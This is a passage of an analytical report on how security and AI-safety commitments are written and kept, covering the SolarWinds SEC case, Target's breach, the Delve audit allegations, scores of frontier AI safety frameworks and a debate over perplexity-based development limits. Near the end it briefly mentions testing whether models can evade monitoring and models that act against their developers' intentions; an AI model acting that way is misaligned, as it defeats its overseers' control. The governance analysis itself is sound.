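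The prospect of an outside check may have changed behavior even though the check has not arrived. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a Redspin survey had already obtained the certification that Phase II would have required or were still working toward it. Redspin is itself an assessor, and contractors that answer its survey may be keener on certification than most. Some may be continuing because the large companies they supply ask for a certificate, or because they expect the requirement to return.

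The suspension also sets back research. Phase II would have let the Pentagon compare outside scores with self-reported ones, requirement by requirement, at many contractors. The comparison would have shown whether the gaps were largest for the loosely worded requirements.

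## Case reports and surveys of practitioners

Lawsuits sometimes reveal how a company rated its own controls while telling customers it followed a standard. The best-documented example involves SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors the networks of businesses and government agencies. Hackers widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service put malicious code into Orion updates, which SolarWinds sent to about 18,000 customers before one of them discovered the code in December 2020. The company later estimated that the attack had affected about 100 of those customers.

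The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors. The case ended without a trial, so much of what happened is still disputed.

### What "follows" meant at SolarWinds

SolarWinds posted a Security Statement on its website in late 2017, and its staff sent it to customers who asked about security. The statement included the claim that "SolarWinds follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework with layered security controls". The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) contrasted this claim with the company's internal scorecards.

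According to the SEC, an October 2018 workbook scored about 100 controls in each of three SolarWinds business units on a scale from 0 to 5. Of the roughly 300 scores, more than 25 were 0 and more than 50 were 1, so at least a quarter were 0 or 1. A 1 meant that the approach was "ad-hoc, inconsistent, or reactive". All three units got a 1 for limiting people's access to only what they needed, and the cloud unit got a 0 for detecting malicious code. SolarWinds sold shares to the public later that month.

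A score of 0 could mean either that there was no evidence of a control or that nobody had assessed it. All the 2018 zeros that the SEC gives as examples were in the cloud unit. SolarWinds says its overall score in 2019 was 3, which it considers strong, but the SEC points to a 1 that year for authentication and identity management. Both figures can be right, since a decent average can hide a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

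SolarWinds also argued that the framework has no minimum score. It called the framework a flexible tool for assessing risks and planning improvements, and said that using it this way is "precisely what following the NIST CSF means". The company had an obvious interest in this reading, but NIST's text supports it. An organization's profile of its current security can include outcomes that it is only trying to achieve, so a company could give itself a 0 on every item, write a plan to improve, and truthfully say that it follows the framework.

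A customer who read the Security Statement could therefore conclude that SolarWinds had assessed itself, but not that it had done well. The SEC had a somewhat better argument about "layered security controls", because the phrase implies that the controls exist, though it doesn't specify which controls or on which systems.

### The 21 controls out of 325

The SEC cites a figure from a separate 2019 review, in which SolarWinds checked some of its products against NIST Special Publication 800-53, a detailed catalogue of security controls. The company wanted to know how much work the products would need to qualify for FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services.

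| Result of the 2019 review | Controls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In place | 21 | 6% |
| Possibly in place, but needing detailed review | 106 | 33% |
| Not in place | 198 | 61% |

Nobody had yet reviewed the middle group in detail, so the true number in place could have been anywhere from 21 to 127. SolarWinds called the review a preliminary self-assessment against "an entirely different set of standards", and said it covered a small group of products that the attack did not affect.

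The SEC replied that many of the controls, such as monitoring for unusual account use, concerned the organization as a whole. It also pointed to testimony by the company's chief information officer that SolarWinds used 800-53 to work out its scores under the Cybersecurity Framework. That testimony weakens the company's claim that the two standards were unrelated. But a company can lack most of the controls in 800-53 and still follow the looser framework, so the review is better evidence of gaps in SolarWinds' security than of a false statement about the framework.

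### The ruling and the dismissal

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims and let the rest proceed. Because a US judge assumes at this stage that the alleged facts are true, his decision was not a finding that anyone had committed fraud. American Banker's *SEC settles with SolarWinds and its CISO over 2020 breach* makes this point about Brown. The judge rejected the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered those statements "corporate puffery", or marketing too general to mislead an investor.

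According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024), the SEC's claims survived for every part of the Security Statement it had challenged, but the judge analyzed only the parts on passwords and access controls. He did not say whether a company with poor scores may claim to follow NIST's framework.

SolarWinds' claim that it enforced complex passwords was easier to test. In November 2019, an outside researcher found that the password "solarwinds123" protected a publicly accessible server for distributing software updates. Brown admitted in an email that the password was very weak.

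Yet this claim was also harder to disprove than it looked. *SolarWinds Dismissed*, by Tannenbaum and Rudawski, reports that in 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, the SEC acknowledged in a joint statement of facts that SolarWinds had used NIST's framework, enforced password complexity, assigned access by role and tested its software for vulnerabilities. One bad password does not disprove a general practice of enforcing good ones, and the Security Statement did not specify how many exceptions would.

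The two sides drew different conclusions from the joint statement. SolarWinds argued in a brief that the SEC "all but concedes the point", as quoted in MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025). The SEC replied that SolarWinds was reinterpreting the evidence with hindsight and that the company's internal documents revealed significant lapses, according to WSHB's *Important Development in Landmark Cybersecurity Case*.

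The parties reached a tentative settlement in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC permanently dropped the case "in the exercise of its discretion" (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). Tannenbaum and Rudawski connect the decision to new enforcement priorities under a new administration, but they also think the evidence proved more favorable to SolarWinds than the SEC had first alleged. Investors settled a separate class action for $26 million, according to *New York City District Council of Carpenters Pension Fund v. SolarWinds Corporation*, a page from BLB&G, the law firm that represented them. Companies settle for many reasons, so the payment doesn't establish that the Security Statement was false.

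The case also does not establish that low scores led to the attack. The SEC alleged that the hackers got in by January 2019 through a remote-access weakness that a network engineer had reported in June 2018. SolarWinds denies that this weakness was a vulnerability and says nobody knows how the hackers got in. A state intelligence service might also have breached a company with much better scores.

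The ruling counts slightly against Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, under which courts come to accept an organization's security program as proof of care. Engelmayer compared what the company had said about passwords and access with what it had allegedly done, and he did not treat adopting a framework as an answer to the claims about them. But the SEC had accused SolarWinds of misleading investors, not of having unreasonable security, and a judge in a negligence case might reason differently.

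### When honest scores become evidence

SolarWinds warned that the lawsuit would discourage security staff from writing frank assessments. The argument was convenient for a defendant, but it fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which firms avoid looking for problems that could cost them money. The SEC built much of its case on scorecards, presentations and emails in which employees described weaknesses. A company that had never assessed itself would have had fewer such documents to hand over, and one that had graded itself leniently would have looked better.

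The SEC's concern was also reasonable. In January 2018, a manager reported hearing that "we don't do some of the things" described in the Security Statement's section on software development. The plan was to work with the development teams during the year. The SEC described this as a scheme to hide a false statement until the company could make it true. A more charitable reading is that the managers had found a gap and were trying to close it. But they left the statement up in the meantime, and customers had no way of knowing about the gap.

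One remedy would be to publish the scores. SolarWinds objected that detailed disclosures would help hackers more than investors. According to American Banker, the SEC said it wanted companies to describe their significant risks by category, without details that would help attackers. Customers would have learned much more from even a broad disclosure, such as "We have not yet limited staff access consistently", than from "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework", and hackers would still have had to find the accounts with too much access.

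### Target and the lapsed certificate

Unlike SolarWinds, the retailer Target had outside certification, and its standard, PCI DSS, was much more exact than SolarWinds's framework. An assessor certified Target as compliant in September 2013. That November, hackers broke into its network and went on to steal about 40 million card numbers.

The card industry usually responds to such cases by saying that the breached company had fallen out of compliance by the time of the attack. This may well be true of many companies, since Stevens and colleagues heard about companies rushing to make repairs in the weeks before an inspection.

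The reply, however, is hard to disprove. An investigator would have to find that a breached company had met every requirement on the day of the breach. If a standard has 250 requirements and a careful company meets each one on 99% of days, independently of the others, the chance that it meets all 250 on a given day is 0.99^250, or about 8%. A thorough investigator would therefore find a lapse at about 92% of such companies, whether or not anyone had attacked them.

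The real figures are unknown, and lapses tend to occur together, which would leave more days with no lapses. But some PCI requirements cover watching for intruders and responding to alerts, so a long theft that nobody stops is almost a violation by itself. The statement that no breached company was fully compliant could therefore be true even if compliance offered no protection.

A better test would examine similar, unbreached companies just as thoroughly. If 60% of them had also lapsed, compared with 92% of the breached companies, compliance would look useful. If the rates were the same, the lapses would explain very little. Investigators could also report whether the hackers had used the lapse, since some lapses, such as an overdue policy review, are unlikely to lead to stolen card numbers.

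In its reply, the industry also overlooks the possibility that the assessor was wrong in the first place, as all six scanning services were when they certified Rahaman and colleagues' flawed shop. Even if the reply is correct, it does little to help a customer who has to decide in November whether to trust a certificate from September.

Target's breach is famous partly because of its size, and certified companies that avoid breaches don't make the news. The case shows that a certified company can suffer a huge theft, but like Pandey's collection of breaches, it cannot show whether certification makes such thefts less likely.

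### Audit reports and the Delve allegations

A more recent dispute concerns whether auditors did any real testing. The startup Delve sells software for preparing security audits. Its customers wanted ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, and businesses often ask for one before they buy software.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (March 2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. In *Delve*, the whistleblower, DeepDelver, alleged that the company gave customers evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that had never happened. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve effectively did the auditors' job itself and produced identical reports for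 all its clients.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the accusations and says the reports look alike because they use standard industry templates. It also reports that several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to competitors. These moves are weak evidence of fraud, because a company has reason to switch once its own customers doubt its audit report, whether or not the report is fraudulent.

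Delve's explanation is plausible for much of the text. Two honest auditors who test the same control may well describe it in the same words, particularly if both companies used the same software to prepare. But templates would not explain identical results. If an auditor checks whether companies promptly closed the accounts of departing employees, the number of departures and the exceptions should vary between companies. The alleged board meetings are even easier to check, since the directors would know whether they had met.

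If the allegations are true, they describe compliance theater that has little to do with vague requirements, because a made-up board meeting is false evidence however a standard is worded. Open-ended standards could still make the deception easier, since a generic description of a company's controls looks less suspicious when there is no exact list of requirements to compare it with.

IANS warns that companies relying on flawed certifications may face legal liability. Some could have acted in good faith. A small startup buys this kind of service because it doesn't know what an audit involves, so it may not recognize a bad one. But DeepDelver alleges that customers had to choose between adopting fake evidence and doing most of the work by hand. Anyone who signed minutes for a meeting that never took place would have known the evidence was fake.

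The case is also little help in estimating how common sham reports are. Outsiders find it hard to tell a competent forgery from an honest audit, so most known cases are ones in which somebody complained. A professional body could estimate the rate better with random repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

### Forty security professionals

The people who run security programs see failures that never reach a court or a newspaper. Stevens and colleagues surveyed 40 of them in the US for a 2022 study of measures that go beyond compliance requirements. Fourteen worked in government, 11 in information technology, and the rest in education, healthcare, consumer services and finance. More than half were managers, and the group averaged about 15 years of experience.

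Only 10 of the 40 thought compliance was sufficient, while 23 thought it was not and 7 were unsure. However, the researchers describe the question in one place as whether compliance establishes "baseline security" and in another as whether it protects the organization from most threats. The second is a much higher bar, and someone could reasonably think a standard provides a decent baseline but does not stop most attacks.

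Thirty-seven respondents said their organizations had gone beyond what they believed compliance required, including seven of the ten who considered compliance sufficient. This does not necessarily mean the standards had failed, since a minimum standard is supposed to leave room for more. The count also depends on what people think a standard requires. The most common extra measure was multi-factor authentication, which 32 respondents selected, but 33 used NIST's framework, whose wording at the time left unclear whether it required that measure.

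Not all of the respondents' complaints are arguments for stricter wording. One called compliance "so high-level and abstract" that it served mainly to protect leaders from blame. Another said published standards were too inflexible to keep up with new threats and dealt only with known problems. The only respondent from finance thought the standards were sufficient because there were so many, and that the real issue was whether companies could apply them flexibly enough. Someone else said organizations often implemented even the basic controls badly, which is a complaint more about practice than wording.

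The answers also suggest that many organizations with freedom to choose their controls adopted better ones before a rule forced them to, though often not out of foresight. The most common reason for adding measures was a past incident, which 21 respondents mentioned even though the researchers had not specifically asked about breaches. One respondent recalled that after a public data breach, staff were under immediate pressure to show their superiors that they were doing something. Some of the new measures had no direct connection with the incident that prompted them.

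Extra measures can also be theater. One respondent complained that the organization had bought "trash solutions from the lowest bidder" when it added software to detect attacks on its computers. Others reported poorly managed processes and more information than staff could handle. The researchers recommend that standards include guidance on managing and auditing these additions. This seems sensible, though it would also give organizations more paperwork.

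The sample is too small and too selective to estimate how many US security professionals share these views. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 100 responses, they discarded 41 from unqualified people and 19 that were incomplete, leaving 40. The recruitment messages explained the study's purpose, so people with strong opinions about the limits of compliance may have been more likely to take part. Even if the 40 had been a random sample, the share of US security professionals who considered compliance sufficient could plausibly have been anywhere from about 13% to 41%.

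The survey is more useful for finding incentives that an outsider might not think of. Three respondents described how good security can cost a team money. If nothing goes wrong, executives may conclude that the team doesn't need its whole budget and give some of it to another department. After a public breach, embarrassment persuades them to pay for defenses that the security staff may have wanted for years.

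## What frontier AI safety frameworks commit companies to

Most frontier safety frameworks follow from promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

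The second promise takes effect only at a threshold that the company sets for itself. It has the same weakness as the IRS rule that agencies review their access policy after a "significant change". Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments* reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds, though they pledged to take outside advice when setting them. The UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that 27 nations would develop shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, but the companies wrote their own in the meantime.

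### How far the thresholds differ

In its 2025 framework, xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI set its bar for severe harm higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's death threshold but fall short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define "heightened" or "severe".

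These comparisons come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), the most detailed study of the frameworks. It found that no company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. A complete risk tolerance would give both a severity and a probability, as in the paper's example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. xAI's framework gives no probability, so a reader can't tell whether the company would accept a one in ten chance of 100 deaths or only a one in a million chance.

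Companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. Suppose that 10% succeed without the model and 16% with it. Under many frameworks, the company that built the model would decide whether this is "meaningful uplift" or something similar. Eight of the twelve companies in the study scored 10% or less for putting numbers on such thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was more quantitative: a generational improvement in models, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

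### How the study scored them

Stelling and her colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, from no mention in the framework to the highest possible standard. They weighted the criteria by importance within each of four areas, then averaged the four area scores equally. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49% in the four areas, which gave it the highest overall score, 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

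The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best-graded text on every criterion. They call this score the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median | Composite of best practices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

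The researchers graded only what companies published, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't measure how safe it was or show that it was about twice as safe as the median company. A company could score well by promising a lot and doing nothing, and one that protected its models well would still score badly if it wrote little about it. The researchers also checked whether a company described a process without judging whether the process was any good, so a company could earn credit for a clear capability threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model.

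The scores also depend on judgment. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. That probably made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how far independent graders would have differed. The researchers graded against an ideal from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

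Other graders have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers factors such as published safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, though Google DeepMind may have been doing more. The study is therefore good evidence of what outsiders could hold the companies to in 2025, but weak evidence of how the companies behaved.

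### Securing models against theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so almost every other protection depends on keeping the weights secret.

Amazon scored 74% for its measures against theft, the highest of the twelve. It described them over nearly three pages and named specific technology, including AES-256 encryption in GCM mode and a key management service certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard. The ioXt smart home standard, by contrast, did not specify an encryption mode. An outside assessor could check whether Amazon encrypts its weights this way.

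xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0%. An assessor would have to begin by asking xAI what it considered appropriate. The score itself is a little harsh, since the scale reserves 0% for matters that a framework doesn't mention and gives 10% for a bare acknowledgment. But an outsider learns almost nothing from the sentence. Naver, a South Korean company, also scored 0%, Meta scored 10%, and Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%. Both described their measures in detail for less dangerous models and said less about the more dangerous ones.

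The ranking changes on a separate criterion, which covers how much security would be enough. G42 scored 90% for aiming to make it "highly unlikely" that any malicious person or organization, including a state, could obtain the weights. Google DeepMind scored 75% for tying its capability thresholds to security levels published by RAND, a research organization. Meta, which named hardly any measures, also scored 75%, partly for a rule limiting access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. OpenAI scored 10%.

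A company needs both kinds of commitment. Amazon's list does not by itself show that its weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service, or from an employee authorized to use the encryption keys. The IBM device that an insider could trick into releasing a bank's keys was certified under the same family of government standards that Amazon cites. G42's goal covers the right thing, but nobody could prove that G42 had missed it until somebody stole a model. Amazon came closest to connecting the two by using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a system behaves, to verify some of its measures. It scored 50% for this. Eight companies scored 10% or less for showing that their security was sufficient.

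### When a company would stop

Many of the frameworks weakened the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold. Most companies qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The highest score for a policy on pausing was only 50%, which four companies received.

| Company | What it wrote about stopping in 2025 | What it left open |
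|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It would "halt further development" at its critical capability thresholds | Whether it would withdraw a model already in use |
| Anthropic | It would pause training of more capable models, and withdraw released ones as a last resort | It might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones |
| Meta | It would stop development if its mitigations failed | The rule covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat |
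| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | The risk had to be "material and unjustifiable" |

OpenAI and xAI received the same score, even though OpenAI promised to do something that xAI only reserved the right to do. A scale with nothing between 25% and 50% is too coarse to show this difference well, so the companies' wording is more informative than the score.

Meta's rule has a gap. If a competitor released a model that could help with the same attack, Meta's model would no longer "uniquely" enable it, and Meta would have no duty to stop. If two companies used this rule and reached the same capability at the same time, each could cite the other's model as a reason not to stop.

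Google DeepMind and Anthropic also allowed for comparisons with competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk in that case and press the US government to regulate. The argument makes sense for a single decision, since a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may not make anyone much safer, but repeated decisions are more worrying. Suppose that companies take turns releasing models, and each follows a rule that allows 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the starting level, even though every company has followed its own rule.

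Even under the firmer promises, the company's leaders made the final decisions. OpenAI made its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, although its board could reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy had the final say.

### What has changed in the texts

The scores are for frameworks from 2025, and some companies have revised theirs. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were still grading, so the researchers could compare versions line by line. Anthropic issued version 3 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, too late to be scored.

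| Company and period | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Committed to outside testing of its safeguards | No such commitment |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Speeding up substantially from "historical rates" |
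| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Safety arguments "will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Named three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3 | Would pause even if competitors did not | Removed the commitment to pause alone |

All of these changes loosen the commitments. xAI also removed the specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its February draft. OpenAI had earlier dropped a dedicated program, part of the first version of its framework, for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed. No company in the study scored above 10% on finding such risks.

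A company can loosen its framework's wording without weakening protection. It may have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or it may be simplifying its public text while improving its internal procedures. Google DeepMind's framework was also the only one of the twelve to cover all four kinds of risk that the researchers looked for, including harmful manipulation of people. But Google DeepMind and xAI did not explain their changes clearly, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or weakened their commitments. Anthropic published extensive reasons for giving up its commitment to pause even if other companies did not, so readers know what changed and why, though they may find the reasons unconvincing.

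Anthropic has since become more exact about some smaller promises. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October. The goal has a deadline and a test that Anthropic could have failed, which is more than most of the 2025 frameworks offered. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

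Anthropic has also kept revising its thresholds. The contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In October, it set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Depending on its terms, the policy could restore some of what version 3 removed.

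### The case for discretion

Companies can reasonably defend vague wording by saying that nobody yet knows how to write an exact version. Stelling and colleagues point out that no company had set a limit such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. But such a limit could do more harm than good. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A company could therefore meet the limit and announce it while still being easy to attack. It might do better to watch for users who make hundreds of attempts, but the 1% limit doesn't measure whether it does this.

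Rigid commitments may also distort risk assessment. If crossing a threshold automatically stops a project worth billions of dollars, the people who run the tests will be under pressure to find that the model has not crossed it. They might choose tests that are less likely to reveal dangerous capabilities, or give the model less help with the task. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts the same reluctance to look for problems. A company that could respond to a crossed threshold in several ways would have less to fear from an accurate result.

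If immature science fully explained the vagueness, companies would be vague mainly where the science is missing, and the study partly supports this. Even the best existing texts were poor at analyzing and evaluating risks, where the composite score was lowest, at 39%. Measures to keep control of a model that pursues its own goals, which is still an open research problem, had a median score of 6%.

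But companies were just as vague about matters that need no new science. The median score was 0% both for having an executive in charge of risk and for having a management committee on risk, although banks have long had both. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Seven also scored 10% or less for saying how often they would test their models. By contrast, Anthropic set its schedule by both time and computing power, and Naver chose to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. A company can easily change a schedule that turns out to be too slow.

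The gap between 18% and 54% somewhat overstates what a single company could easily do. If one company scores 100% on the first of two criteria and 0% on the second, and another does the reverse, both average 50% but their composite scores 100%, even if a small company lacks the resources to do both well. Taking the best of twelve companies' grades on each criterion also favors grades that happened to be generous. Companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company without a very dangerous model can more easily promise strict controls because it may never have to apply them.

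Even with generous allowance for all this, the defense explains only the vagueness about how much risk is acceptable and how future models will be controlled. It doesn't explain why a company can't name the person responsible, say when it will test or publish its reasons for changing a promise, since none of those would tie it to a bad threshold. The researchers themselves conclude that the frameworks suited internal experimentation better than outside accountability, which matters more now that some laws refer to the frameworks.

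### An exact limit and what it would miss

Late in 2026, the companies argued over a proposal for a much more exact measure. In September, six of them had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the companies had agreed under the accord to establish standards, and offered his company's proposal as a contribution.

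Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made the proposal on 22 November. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If the model gives the N tokens that actually appear the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

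loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing evenly among four options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, so progress in prediction is the thing to track.

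Companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A limit on loss would be much clearer than one based on "meaningful uplift", and it would apply before a company had finished turning the raw model into a product. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, which gives competitors a better view of OpenAI's position.

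Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called the measure an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks such as coding and gets rewarded for good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the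 more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing how it trains. He expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In the same reply, Kaplan also said that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

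Perplexity is also harder to compare between companies than the formula suggests. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500, but the first divides it into 250 tokens and the second into 200. Their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2, although neither model is better. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but each company would still be testing on its own text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports from Kaplan's post that only the shapes of the two companies' published curves are comparable for that reason.

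OpenAI's own figures show how much a limit could miss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post broadly favorable to the proposal, notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 but probably little else from OpenAI until GPT-5.3. OpenAI concedes that it measured loss on a small amount of text, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

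The limit could still do some good, since slowing progress by even a quarter would give safety researchers more time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a limit would cut the speed of progress by half at most. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their effort into later training.

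Some of the criticism applies only to using loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan wants companies to track three more things: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers than loss is, but much harder to measure. A company testing whether a model can evade monitoring has to choose the monitor, the tasks and how hard the model tries, and a competitor could reasonably choose differently.

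Pachocki's proposal is also less exact about when a limit can be lifted than about the limit itself. Companies may cross a limit once their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a particular milestone, but someone still has to define that milestone and judge whether a company has reached it.

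## What AI companies have done under their commitments, and what the law now requires

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the models' weights and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that all 16 companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024.

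The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the White House text. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, not leaks or news reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

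The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labeling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | 35% |
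| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points anyway. The other half averaged 84%. The bottom score may be slightly too high. The paper gives it as both 17% and 23%, and the difference is entirely due to Palantir, which scores 0% in the text and 100% in the detailed results.

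### Whether companies broke the vague promises more often

The researchers considered the commitment on societal risks the clearest example of vague wording. Companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, without specifying how much would be enough. Yet they averaged 55% on this commitment, a little above the 49% average across all eight.

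This probably reflects generous scoring. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if the company also did something that undermined the goal. Meta earned its point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Scores were much lower when the criteria were stricter. To get the point for empowering its safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection did. Companies averaged 69% on the other three parts of the same commitment.

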